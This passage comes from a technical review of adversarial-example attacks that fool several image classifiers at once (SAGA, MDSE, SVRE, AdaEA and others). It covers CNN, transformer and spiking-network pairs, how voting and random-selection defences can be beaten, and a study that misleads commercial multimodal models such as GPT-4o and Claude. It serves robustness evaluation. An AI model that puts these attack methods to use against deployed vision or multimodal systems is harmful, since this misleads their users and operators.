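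$U$ is the list of available surrogates, and $A(u)$ is the step that the attack would take with surrogate $u$ (here $u$ does not denote steepness). The chosen surrogate can change between images and between steps.

Trying several surrogates fits the earlier finding that no surrogate was best for every network. It takes extra computation because each candidate needs a backward pass to find its step and a forward pass to check the loss. MDSE always includes the arctangent, piecewise linear and erfc surrogates, and adds others for particular SNNs.

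### How often do the attacks fool both models?

Xu and colleagues report joint rates, whereas SAGA's are averages. They use a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR and 0.062 on ImageNet. For the single-model attacks, they again give the result for whichever source model worked better.

On CIFAR-10, the best single-model attack fooled both ViT-L-16 and the directly trained SEW ResNet on 12.5% of the images. SAGA with equal weights fooled both on 23.9%, Auto-SAGA on 93.8% and MDSE on 96.8%. For this pair, adaptive weights added about 70 percentage points, and mixing surrogates added another three.

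The next table gives results for other pairs. The best single-model rate is the highest among MIM, PGD and Auto-PGD. The converted VGG has 10 time steps on CIFAR and 5 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Pair | Best single-model attack | SAGA, equal weights | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L-16 and directly trained VGG | 10.7% | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-101x3 and SEW ResNet | 17.3% | 58.7% | 95.7% |
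| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 and SEW ResNet | 18.5% | 26.6% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SEW ResNet and converted VGG | 15.3% | 18.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 and converted VGG | 90.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L-16 and SEW ResNet | 28.3% | 74.5% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L-16 and converted VGG | 25.7% | 33.0% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SEW ResNet and converted VGG | 41.7% | 45.3% | 64.3% |
| ImageNet | ViT-L-16 and SEW ResNet | 66.1% | 73.7% | 97.3% |
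| ImageNet | BiT-152x4 and SEW ResNet | 30.8% | 89.2% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 and SEW ResNet | 83.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | SEW ResNet and converted VGG | 91.4% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The average joint rate over the 13 CIFAR-10 pairs was 32% for the best single-model attack, 47% for SAGA and 94% for MDSE. In the same order, the averages were 39%, 62% and 86% over the 13 CIFAR-100 pairs, and 66%, 90% and 99% over the seven ImageNet pairs.

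These results confirm that low transfer doesn't stop an attacker who has both models. Examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled the SEW ResNet only 8.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, yet for nearly every image, some perturbation within the same budget fooled both models.

On CIFAR-10, MDSE did not improve on single-model Auto-PGD for VGG-16 and the SNN converted from it, since Auto-PGD already reached 90.7%. SAGA with equal weights did slightly worse than Auto-PGD on this pair and much worse on VGG-16 and the converted ResNet, also on CIFAR-10, where it reached 77.3% compared with 88.8%. On the other two datasets, MDSE improved on the best single-model attack for VGG-16 and its converted SNN, reaching 84.0% compared with 73.1% on CIFAR-100 and 100.0% compared with 87.7% on ImageNet.

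MDSE had its lowest success rates on both CIFAR datasets against the pair of SNNs, possibly because both gradients are estimates and neither model supplies an exact gradient to offset the other's errors. It reached 100% against the same combination on ImageNet, but that test was much easier because the budget was larger and both networks were less accurate.

### An untuned baseline makes the new attacks look better

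The comparison between SAGA and MDSE is not quite fair, because Xu and colleagues ran SAGA with a weight of 0.5 on both models in every pair. In SAGA's original tests, that setting had left ViT-L-16 with 94.9% accuracy, and tuning the weights had raised the joint rate by at least 43 percentage points. Tuning might not have helped as much with SNNs, but poor weights must explain part of the published difference of about 47 points between SAGA and MDSE on CIFAR-10.

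The new attacks avoid tuning weights for every pair of models, which is a real advantage, though MDSE also has settings to choose. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10,000 or 100,000 for the weights and a step size of 0.005 or 0.01, and reported the best result over several combinations of surrogates.

A smaller test on VGG-16 and a directly trained spiking ResNet-18 includes a better baseline, M-DI-FGSM. This older attack uses momentum and random resizing of the image. It can also combine the gradients of several models, with weights that the attacker sets by hand.

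| Attack | CIFAR-10, 0.031, 19 steps | CIFAR-10, 0.031, 40 steps | CIFAR-10, 0.059, 19 steps | ImageNet, 0.031, 19 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-DI-FGSM on one model | 24.9% | 23.3% | 58.9% | 62.0% |
| SAGA, equal weights | 31.9% | 26.6% | 60.4% | 69.8% |
| M-DI-FGSM on both models | 82.8% | 86.6% | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| MDSE | 88.4% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

MDSE was better than the older multi-model attack in every column, but by at most seven points. Most of the improvement over single-model attacks therefore didn't require adaptive weights or a choice of surrogates. The test doesn't show why M-DI-FGSM did so much better than SAGA. Momentum, random resizing, better weights or a different way of combining the models could each be responsible.

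SAGA's joint rate fell from 31.9% to 26.6% when it took 40 steps instead of 19. More steps should help an attack that makes progress on both models. One would expect this fall if the attack mostly keeps working on the model it has already fooled and perhaps undoes some of its effect on the other.

### Pairs of adversarially trained SNNs

The attacks are much less effective against pairs of adversarially trained SNNs. The table gives Xu and colleagues' joint rates on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, for the four training methods described earlier. The one-surrogate column shows MDSE without its surrogate selection, which amounts to Auto-SAGA.

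| Pair | Best single-model attack | SAGA, equal weights | Adaptive weights, one surrogate | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM and TIC | 8.6% | 7.1% | 22.2% | 25.4% |
| FAT and TIC | 10.3% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| DM and FAT | 22.2% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| DM and HIRE | 8.5% | 13.8% | 21.4% | 38.5% |
| FAT and HIRE | 11.6% | 12.0% | 22.6% | 47.1% |
| TIC and HIRE | 57.8% | 38.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |

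For DM and TIC, adaptive weights raised the joint rate from 8.6% to 22.2%, while choosing among surrogates added 3.2 points. For HIRE paired with either DM or FAT, choosing among surrogates added more than adaptive weights did. HIRE's apparent robustness also depended more on the surrogate than any other method's did. An attacker who picked the right surrogate for HIRE in advance might get the same benefit without trying several at each step.

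In a separate test on DM and FAT, Xu and colleagues varied the number of surrogates. MDSE succeeded 23.2% of the time with one surrogate, 28.4% with four, 27.6% with five and 29.7% with seven. Auto-PGD's success rate stayed between 20.1% and 22.2%. When both attacks used the same single surrogate, adaptive weights gained only 1.5 points over Auto-PGD on this pair.

On CIFAR-100, MDSE's joint rates ranged from 38.5% for DM and TIC to 79.3% for TIC and HIRE. The networks trained with DM and FAT labelled only about 41% of clean CIFAR-100 images correctly, so these rates apply to a small and probably easy part of the dataset.

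The low rates may make the pairs look more secure than they are. An attack can't fool both models more often than it fools the one that is harder to fool, and MDSE moves the pixels by fixed steps, much as PGD does. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the DM network alone at most 38.7% of the time and the FAT network at most 47.9%. MDSE's rates for the same two networks paired with HIRE were 38.5% and 47.1%, so adding HIRE gave almost no extra protection against this kind of attack. Adding TIC seemed to help, since MDSE's rates for DM and FAT paired with TIC were 25.4% and 27.1%, even though PGD fooled the TIC network alone almost every time.

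Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size, fooled the DM network 56.0% of the time and the FAT network 73.2% of the time when it attacked each one separately. An obvious next test is to combine its step-size rule with MDSE's blended gradient, which would probably raise the rate of fooling both networks at once in every pair that includes DM or FAT.

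## Do several source models help against a target the attacker cannot inspect?

SAGA, Auto-SAGA and MDSE need the weights of every model the attacker wants to fool. If the target is hidden, the attacker can still optimise one image against several models of their own, but the attack succeeds only if the target also mislabels the image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) lists optimising against several models as a way to raise transfer when the attacker can't send the target any test images.

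*Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares the source models to training data and the hidden model to test data. A perturbation can overfit one source model much as a classifier can overfit a small training set, and using more source models should make this less likely.

### Four CNNs against a fifth

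Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, proposed that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They took 100 ImageNet images that five CNNs all labelled correctly, optimised each image against four of them, and tested the result on the fifth CNN. The next table compares the transfer rates with those of the best single source for each target, though an attacker would not know in advance which source is best.

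| Hidden target | Best single source | Four sources |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 95% | 95% |

Against GoogLeNet, VGG-16 alone did as well as four sources. But the four-source perturbations were smaller, with a root mean square change of about 17 on the 0 to 255 scale, compared with about 23 for single sources. Both are large by later standards, since a budget of 16/255 limits the root mean square change to 16.

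The difference was greater for targeted attacks. With one source, another model assigned the attacker's chosen label to at most 4% of the images. With four sources, the rate was 38% to 46% for the ResNets, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet. The four-source perturbations were larger than the single-source ones (about 30 steps compared with 23), although Liu and colleagues (2016) report that allowing larger changes didn't improve single-source attacks.

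They also sent targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose model and training data they didn't know. Clarifai returned labels close to the target label for 18% of the images made using four source models and 2% of those made using only VGG-16. The four-source images again had larger perturbations, and the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough.

### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

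An attacker can combine $K$ models at three points. Below, $p_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the correct class $y$, $l_k$ is its vector of logits (the scores before they become probabilities), $J_k$ is its loss, and $w_k$ is its weight, usually $1/K$.

| What the attack averages | Combined loss |
|---|---|
| Probabilities | $-\log \sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)$ |
| Logits | $-\log\, \mathrm{softmax}\big(\sum_k w_k\, l_k(x)\big)_y$ |
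| Losses | $\sum_k w_k\, J_k(x,y)$ |

Whether the attack averages losses, probabilities or logits affects how much each model contributes to the gradient. Suppose there are two classes and two models. One model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, while the other has been fooled and gives it 10%. If the attack averages losses, a change in the gap between the fooled model's two logits counts 900 times as much as the same change in the other model. The factor is 90 for probabilities and 1 for logits. Averaging logits therefore prevents a very confident model from contributing almost nothing to the gradient, although a model with larger-scale logits can still dominate.

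Liu and colleagues (2016) averaged the source models' probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues averaged the logits, which they describe as better. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), an attack that averaged logits from four CNNs, blurred the gradient and randomly resized the image fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

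### Reducing the variance between sources

An attack that averages the sources treats them as one combined model and can overfit to that model. Xiong and colleagues developed the stochastic variance reduced ensemble attack (SVRE) to try to prevent this. Before each real step, SVRE tests trial changes to the image using one randomly chosen source at a time.

At the current image $x_t$, SVRE first computes the combined gradient $g^{ens}$ over all sources. It then copies the image and takes $M$ trial steps. For each one it picks a source $k$ at random and computes

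$$\tilde g_m = \nabla J_k(\tilde x_m) - \big(\nabla J_k(x_t) - g^{ens}\big)$$

where $\tilde x_m$ is the trial image. The bracket measures how far source $k$ differed from the combined gradient at the start, and subtracting it removes most of that model's peculiarity. Suppose three sources have gradients of 3, −1 and 1 at some pixel, so the average is 1. If SVRE picks the second source and its gradient at the trial image is −1.1, the corrected value is −1.1 − (−1 − 1) = 0.9. Without the correction, this source would have pushed the pixel the wrong way for the group.

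SVRE adds the corrected gradients to a running total with momentum, and each trial step follows the sign of that total. After the last trial step, it discards the trial image, adds the total to a second momentum term, and moves the real image along the sign of the result. The corrections cancel on average only if $g^{ens}$ is the mean of the separate gradients, which is true when the attack averages losses but only approximately true when it averages logits.

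Xiong and colleagues report that SVRE transfers significantly better than plain averaging. But their undefended models were all CNNs or close relatives, so these tests don't show whether SVRE helps across architecture families.

### Mixing CNNs and transformers

*An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3) and two small transformers (ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny) as sources. The hidden targets were four transformers and four CNNs, two of which were BiT models. At a budget of 8/255, SVRE raised the average success rate on the CIFAR datasets by only about 3% over plain averaging.

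Their own attack, AdaEA, raised it by more than 15% over SVRE on CIFAR-10. At every step it tests how well each source's gradient works on the other sources. If $s_{k,i}$ is the loss of model $k$ after a step along model $i$'s gradient, the score of model $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\beta}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{s_{k,i}}{s_{k,k}}$$

A softmax turns the scores into weights. With $\beta = 10$, small differences in score produce large differences in weight. Suppose a step on the first of two sources produces half as much loss in the second as the second's own step does, and the ratio in the other direction is 0.3. The weights are then 88% and 12%. AdaEA therefore favours the source whose perturbations transfer best, whereas Auto-SAGA shifts weight to the known models it hasn't yet fooled.

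AdaEA also sets the gradient to zero at pixels where the source models' gradients point in strongly conflicting directions. It treats each source's gradient at a pixel as a vector of three colour values, and zeroes the gradient there if the average cosine similarity between these vectors is −0.3 or lower.

The reported gains are averages over CNN and transformer targets together, so they don't show how much of the gap between the families remains.

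### From one source to 64

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a different team from the one behind the 2016 study, increased the number of sources much further. They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers, drew random sets of 1 to 64 from them, and ran targeted attacks at a budget of 8/255 on 100 images. The seven hidden targets included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models. For $T$ sources, the success rate roughly followed

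$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target model and on the label the attacker wants. Each doubling of the number of sources therefore adds the same number of percentage points. The 32 sources added between 32 and 64 gain no more than the one added between 1 and 2. The paper calls the convergence exponential, but a straight line against the logarithm means diminishing returns. The line must also flatten eventually, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

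In a comparison of attack algorithms with the same settings, the best one made Swin-v2 label 65% of the images "car", compared with 58% for ConvNeXt and 79% for ResNeXt-50. Yu and colleagues' targeted attacks from single source models had hardly transferred, even at twice this budget. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues (2024) lowered the budget to 2/255 because the success rate easily reached 100% at larger budgets, which left no trend to measure.

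Using more source models also raised attack success against defended models, by more than 20% for adversarially trained classifiers and by more than 30% for DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before it is classified.

The logarithmic trend appeared only with attacks that reduce conflict between the models' gradients, such as SVRE and the common weakness attack (CWA), which searches for perturbations near a flat optimum of every source model. MIM also improved with more source models, but by less. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that its average gradient shrank towards zero as they added models, and they say this stalls the attack. Shrinkage alone can't stall MIM, because it uses only the sign of the gradient and so takes a full step however small the gradient is. More likely, the conflicting gradients average to a direction that works on few of the models.

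### Large multimodal models

The same study attacked nine multimodal models, which answer questions about images in text. Its sources were 12 CLIP-style encoders, networks that learn from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The attack moves the altered image's vector towards that of a picture of the target object in all 12 encoders at once. These are the success rates for four of the models:

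| Model | "Cat", 8/255 | "Cat", 16/255 | "Car", 8/255 | "Car", 16/255 | Average of five labels, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 99% | 22% | 52% | 86% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 91% | 18% | 42% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 92% | 16% | 50% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 48% | 88% | 21% | 48% | 79% |

The abstract claims success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, which is true at the larger budget for "cat", "ship" and "bird", but not for "deer" (89%) or "car". The test was also lenient, because an attack counted as successful if another language model judged that the description mentioned the target object, even if it also mentioned what was in the original picture. A stricter test, which rejected images that the model described as noisy or altered, gave rates above 30% for most labels at 8/255.

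These results show that an attacker could make commercial models describe an object that is not in the image, without access to the models' weights. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Number or variety?

The scaling experiment can't separate the effect of the number of sources from that of their variety, because random sets become more varied as they grow. Only 11 of the 64 classifiers use self-attention. A random set contains none of these 83% of the time with one source, 46% with four and 3% with 16. Part of the gain from adding sources may therefore come from including the target's family for the first time.

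A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of three unrelated parts. A part common to all models makes up 5% of its squared length, a part common to its family 15%, and a part of its own 80%. The cosine similarity between the average gradient of $n$ CNNs and the gradient of a hidden ViT is then

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.2 + 0.8/n}}$$

The similarity to the hidden ViT is 0.05 for one CNN, 0.08 for four and 0.11 for 64. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each CNN, but not what all CNNs share. With two CNNs and two ViTs as sources, the similarity to the hidden ViT is 0.22, twice as high as with 64 CNNs. However, the similarity to a hidden CNN is lower with this mixed set (0.22) than with four CNNs (0.32). The percentages are invented, and real gradients don't divide so neatly into shared and individual parts.

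No published experiment seems to hold the number of sources fixed and vary only their families. The 2016 study comes closest, although it used only CNNs. Each hidden ResNet had two other ResNets among its four sources, and targeted attacks on it succeeded 38% to 46% of the time. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no relatives among their sources, and the rates were 24% and 11%. This suggests that including relatives of the target helps, but it may simply be harder to make VGG-16 and GoogLeNet output a chosen label.

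Using random resizing, Yu and colleagues made adversarial examples on one source model at a time. Examples made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-L/16 only 2.9% of the time, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled it 78.6% of the time. Against VGG-16, the rates were 76.3% from ResNet-50 and 38.8% from ViT-B/16. These single-source results also give an attacker who doesn't know the target's family good reason to include both convolutional and transformer sources.

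Using more source models can help even when they all have the same architecture. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) used one to five ResNet-18 networks to choose search directions for an attack that also queries the target. After 10,000 queries, the median size of an untargeted perturbation fell from 1.66 with one source to 0.98 with five. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), success also rose as the number of sources grew from 4 to 10 to 20. Both attacks use the target's outputs, so the gains might be different for an attacker who can't query it.

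None of these multi-source experiments includes a spiking network. An ordinary CNN is probably a good source for attacking a converted SNN, because converted SNNs share most of the weaknesses of the networks they were converted from. It isn't clear which sources would help against a directly trained SNN like the SEW ResNet.

### Choosing one source well

How well an attack transfers depends on the source model's training as well as its family. In Mahmood and colleagues' black-box test, the attacker had 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Against ViT-L-16, a ViT-B-32 trained from scratch was a worse source than VGG-16, while a pre-trained ViT-B-32 was much better than either.

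Replacing VGG-16 with the pre-trained ViT raised the share of images that fooled ViT-L-16 from 15.6% to 47.0%. The gain was about as large as the one from ten times as much training data in a similar test. With VGG-16 as the source and ViT-B-16 as the target, using all the training images instead of 10% raised the rate from 20.1% to 53.2%. (The text of the supplement assigns this last result to ViT-L-16, but the table shows that the target was ViT-B-16.)

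If the attacker has little training data, a model from the target's architecture family that must be trained from scratch is a poor addition to the set of source models. A public pre-trained model is likely to work better and take fewer resources.

### The cost of each added source

With plain averaging, each added source requires one more forward and backward pass per step. The attacker can run the models one after another, so they don't all have to fit in memory together. The newer methods need more computation. SVRE takes four trial steps per source before each real step, and each trial step needs one or two gradients, depending on whether the attack stores the sources' gradients at $x_t$. AdaEA computes two gradients per source and tests every source's step on every source.

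| Method | Work per step with 4 sources | Work per step with 64 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4 gradients | 64 gradients |
| SVRE | 20 to 36 gradients | 320 to 576 gradients |
| AdaEA | 8 gradients and 16 forward passes | 128 gradients and 4,096 forward passes |

If both methods used equal computation, plain averaging would get five to nine times as many steps as SVRE. The main attack in the scaling study combines CWA with gradients from several randomly altered copies of the image. With 64 source models and 40 steps, it needs 2,560 gradients per image for each copy. Under the logarithmic trend, each doubling of this computation adds the same number of percentage points.

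## When is a multi-model attack needed, and when is one model enough?

Whether an attacker needs SAGA or Auto-SAGA depends on which weights they have and on how the defence chooses its output from several models. Mahmood and colleagues discuss three rules for this choice. Random selection picks one model for each image and returns its label. Majority voting returns the label that most models give. Absolute consensus returns a label only if all the models give the same one, and otherwise flags the image as adversarial.

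### How much a joint attack can add

Suppose a defence has two models and the attacker has the weights of both. A white-box attack on one model always fools it, and a share $t$ of the resulting images also fools the other. Under random selection, the defence picks the source model half the time and is then always wrong. The other half of the time it is wrong at rate $t$. The attack's expected success rate is therefore

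$$\frac{1+t}{2}$$

Since no attack can succeed more than 100% of the time, a joint attack can add at most $(1-t)/2$. If the attacker must fool both models with the same image, the single-model attack succeeds at rate $t$, so a joint attack can add up to $1-t$.

| What counts as success | One model attacked, t = 26.3% | Most a joint attack can add | One model attacked, t = 90% | Most a joint attack can add |
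|---|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen model is wrong | 63.15% | 36.85 points | 95% | 5 points |
| Both models are wrong | 26.3% | 73.7 points | 90% | 10 points |

On ImageNet, adversarial examples made on the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-152x4 26.3% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues use this rate to show how a defender could overestimate the benefit of adding a second model. White-box MIM fools the ViT every time, so adding BiT seems to raise average accuracy under attack from 0% to 36.85%, but this assumes the attacker ignores BiT. Tuned SAGA, which attacks both models together, had an average success rate of 87.3%. That leaves average accuracy at 12.7%, about 24 points lower than the defender would expect.

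The attacker should also choose the source model whose examples transfer better. Examples made on BiT-152x4 fooled the same ViT only 13.5% of the time, which gives a success rate of 56.75% when one of the two models is selected at random.

If an attack on one of $n$ models transfers to each of the others at the same rate $t$, it succeeds $(1+(n-1)t)/n$ of the time. For ten models, this is 33.7% at $t = 0.263$ and 91% at $t = 0.9$. Adding models helps against a single-model attack only if adversarial examples rarely transfer between them.

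A better single-model attack raises $t$ and leaves less for a joint attack to add. Adaptive token tuning, for example, raised the average transformer-to-CNN transfer rate on ImageNet from 36% to 73%. If one of two models is picked at random to classify the image, attacking only one of them would succeed 86.5% of the time at $t = 0.73$, about as often as tuned SAGA did. This comparison is rough because BiT-152x4 was an unusually hard target and wasn't among those CNNs. If the attack must fool both models, a joint attack could still add up to 27 points at that transfer rate.

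### Voting and rejection

With three models, an attacker who has fooled one needs only one more for a majority of wrong answers. If the source always fails and the other two models fail at rates $t_1$ and $t_2$, at least one of them fails at the rate

$$t_1 + t_2 - t_{12}$$

where $t_{12}$ is the share of images on which both fail. With both rates at 26.3%, the result is 45.7% if the two models fail independently and 26.3% if they always fail together.

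The success of a single-model attack against a majority vote depends heavily on which models vote. On CIFAR-10, examples made on ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-101x3 44.7% of the time and ResNet-56 13.0%. In a vote among these three models, the attack would produce at least two wrong answers on between 45% and 58% of images. In a vote among ViT-B-16, ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3, an attack on ViT-B-16 would make both ViT models wrong on about 89% of images, whatever BiT-101x3 answered. Mahmood and colleagues consider majority voting a weak test because the attacker doesn't have to fool every model, and they expect diminishing returns from adding more models.

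Two wrong answers don't always win the vote, though. If one model labels a dog a cat, another labels it a horse and the third gets it right, each label has one vote, and the outcome depends on how the defence breaks ties.

Matching labels matter even more under absolute consensus. If two models return different wrong labels, the defence flags the image and the attack fails. Let $m$ be the share of jointly misclassified images on which the two wrong labels match. A single-model attack then succeeds at rate $tm$. If $m$ were one half, the rate would be about 13% for $t = 0.263$ and 45% for $t = 0.9$. So a joint attack may be needed even for two models with very high transfer if the defence rejects images on which they disagree.

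SAGA and Auto-SAGA aren't designed for this rule. They move each model away from the correct label, but nothing in them makes the models settle on the same wrong one, and their joint success rates don't require it. An attacker could instead choose a wrong label $y'$ and lower every model's loss for it:

$$\min_{\|x_{adv}-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_m \alpha_m L_m(x_{adv},y')$$

On CIFAR-10, an attacker could try all nine wrong labels and keep any that works. ImageNet has 999 wrong labels, so the attacker would probably start with the few to which the models already give the highest scores.

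Attacking one model is enough if the attacker only wants the defence to reject good images. The two models disagree if the attack fools only one of them, or if it fools both into giving different wrong labels. A defence that stops a machine or calls a human operator whenever its models disagree might be easy to disrupt this way.

Mahmood and colleagues choose random selection for their own tests because absolute consensus typically flags many clean images. This objection is much stronger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, ViT-L-16 labels 99.1% of clean images correctly and BiT-101x3 labels 98.7%, so both must be right on at least 97.8%, and consensus would flag few clean images. On ImageNet, the two accuracies are 85.4% and 85.3%, so both models could be right on as few as 70.7% of images.

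### Cases where one model is enough

An attacker with a single known target has no reason to include other models. By the rough calculation given earlier, sharing a perturbation equally between two unrelated gradients raises each model's loss about 29% less than a separate attack would.

One model is also usually enough when the defence's models are closely related. On ImageNet, examples made on the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 fooled ViT-B-16 90.9% of the time, which gives an attack success rate of about 95% when the defence picks one of the two at random. Models from the same family don't always transfer this well, as the two BiT models on ImageNet showed. Transfer can also depend on which model is the source. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B-32 examples fooled ViT-B-16 84.1% of the time, but ViT-B-16 examples fooled ViT-B-32 only 57.1% of the time. If the attack always fools its source model, then against a random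 choice between these two it succeeds 92% of the time from ViT-B-32 and 79% from ViT-B-16.

A single-model attack is also enough against a converted SNN and its parent CNN, at least on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues found that single-model Auto-PGD fooled both VGG-16 and its converted SNN on 90.7% of images, compared with 90.6% for Auto-SAGA. The difference is small, but it contradicts their statement that Auto-SAGA always had the highest success rate.

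The tie didn't recur on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, where the multi-model attack did clearly better, though the CIFAR-100 gap may be overstated. In separate transfer tests by Xu and colleagues, PGD examples made on VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 89.1% of the time and its ten-step SNN 88.1% of the time. If both rates apply to the same images, at least 77.2% of the examples fooled both models, more than the best single-model result in the pair test. The two tests probably used different attack settings or images.

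Random selection gives little protection if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. An image that fools just one of the two models gets a wrong answer within three attempts 87.5% of the time. The defender could prevent this by always using the same model for the same image, although the attacker might then trigger a new random selection by changing one pixel.

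An attacker who has the weights of only one of the two models can't run a true joint attack. If the attack always fools that model, it still succeeds at least half the time against a defence that picks one of the two models at random. Against a defence that fails only when both models are fooled, the attacker depends entirely on transfer to the hidden model, and may do better by adding a source model that resembles it.

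### Black-box tests of a ViT and a BiT model

An attacker without any of the weights can't compute SAGA's gradients, so Mahmood and colleagues asked whether a mixed pair could at least resist black-box attacks. They paired ViT-L-16 with BiT-101x3 on the CIFAR datasets and with BiT-152x4 on ImageNet, using random selection throughout. The defence's expected clean accuracy is the average of its two models' accuracies, so it loses little accuracy when both models are accurate.

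They first ran RayS, which sees only the label that the defence returns and had 10,000 queries per image. They report that the pair improved accuracy under attack by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet. They call this the most significant result of their paper, but the text doesn't name the single model that serves as the baseline. (Their conclusion mentions improvements of up to 60%, which is also lower than two of these figures.)

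The supplement reports CIFAR-10 accuracies under RayS of 14.5% for ViT-L-16 alone, 3.7% for BiT-101x3 and 0.8% for ResNet-56. The main comparison includes the ViT and the ResNet as single models, so the pair's accuracy was about 81% if the ViT was the baseline and 67% if the ResNet was. Either way, RayS was far less successful against the pair than against either of its members.

In the other test, Mahmood and colleagues used the transfer attack described earlier, with a source model trained on the defence's labels for all the training images. They ran it only on CIFAR-10 because of the computation it needs. The source was a ViT-B-32 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, which the defence's models had also learned from, and CNN sources produced weaker attacks. The pair still labelled 57% of the adversarial examples correctly, 26.2 points more than a single model.

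The 57% probably overstates how well the pair resists this attacker. In the same researchers' transfer study, MIM examples made on an ordinary pre-trained ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-L-16 75.5% of the time and BiT-101x3 62.0% of the time. If the defense picked one of the two models at random, its accuracy would be about 31%. This attack needs no queries, and the attacker in the 57% test had everything needed to train a model like ViT-B-32.

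It isn't clear why the source trained on the defence's outputs did so much worse. Wrong labels are very unlikely to be the reason, since both models in the pair classify almost all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The training schedule or image size may have differed.

### Do random answers upset the query search?

Mahmood and colleagues attribute the pair's black-box robustness to low transfer. Random selection could also explain it, because RayS relies on consistent answers. RayS picks a pattern of pixel changes, uses binary search to find how far the image must move along that pattern before the label changes, and then alters the pattern to shorten the distance.

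Suppose that, for one pattern of pixel changes, the BiT model fails once the pixels have moved by 0.020 and the ViT fails at 0.050, with a budget of 0.031. RayS tests a distance of 0.025. The BiT model would return a wrong label, but half the time the defence uses the ViT, which is still correct. When that happens, RayS searches only larger distances. It may end up outside the budget even though the image at 0.025 always fools the BiT model.

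The CIFAR-10 figures suggest that something like this happened often. If every image RayS produced had fooled at least one of the two models, a random choice between them would have been wrong at least half the time. Accuracy was 67% or more, so at least a third of the images fooled neither model. Yet when RayS attacked only the BiT model, it succeeded on 96.3% of images. Low transfer explains why an image that fools one model doesn't fool the other, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many images fooled neither.

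The CIFAR-100 result supports the same conclusion. The pair's accuracy was 73 points above the baseline, so it was at least 73%, which means that at least 46% of the images fooled neither model. The ImageNet result does not support this conclusion, because the pair's accuracy would be only about 35% if ResNet-50 was the baseline.

Low transfer still matters, because choosing between two models at random adds noise only where they disagree. Two models with identical weaknesses would always give the same answer, and disagreement is presumably more common between models from different families. The protection therefore seems to come from low transfer and random selection together, and could be much smaller if the same two models answered by a fixed rule.

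An attacker could also adapt to the noise by repeating each query. If an image fools one of the two models, five identical queries all return the correct label only 3% of the time. A search that counts any wrong answer as a success needs up to five times as many queries, but it has to fool only the weaker model. If it fooled the BiT model as often as RayS did when attacking that model alone, its average success rate against the pair would be at least 48%, compared with at most 33% in the published test.

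To find images that fool both models, the attacker can require five wrong answers in a row and stop testing an image at the first correct one. An image that fools just one model then takes only about two queries on average, and passes by luck 3% of the time.

### What a fair test must include

A fair test of a mixed-architecture defence starts with a white-box joint attack, even if the defender expects to keep the model parameters secret. Attacks on randomised defences usually average the gradient over the defence's random choices. For two models picked with equal probability, this means weighting their gradients equally. SAGA with equal weights does nearly the same thing, and it fooled the CIFAR-10 pair far less often than SAGA with tuned weights. A tester who used the usual method would have considerably overestimated the defence, so the gradient weights need to be tuned or adjusted automatically.

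The test should compare the joint attack with the best attack on each model alone, using current transfer methods as well as PGD and MIM. It should report each model's error rate and the share of images that fool all the models. If the defence rejects images on which the models disagree, the test should also count how often the models agree on the same wrong label and how many clean images the defence rejects.

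Black-box tests need sources from every family in the defence, including pre-trained models that never query it. Query attacks should repeat their queries if the answers are random. Two control experiments would help to separate the effect of randomness from that of low transfer:

- The same ViT and BiT model could answer by a fixed rule, for example by averaging their probabilities. This would keep the difference between the architectures but remove the noise.
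- Two closely related ViTs could answer by random selection. If RayS did almost as badly against them as against the mixed pair, mixing families would be adding little.

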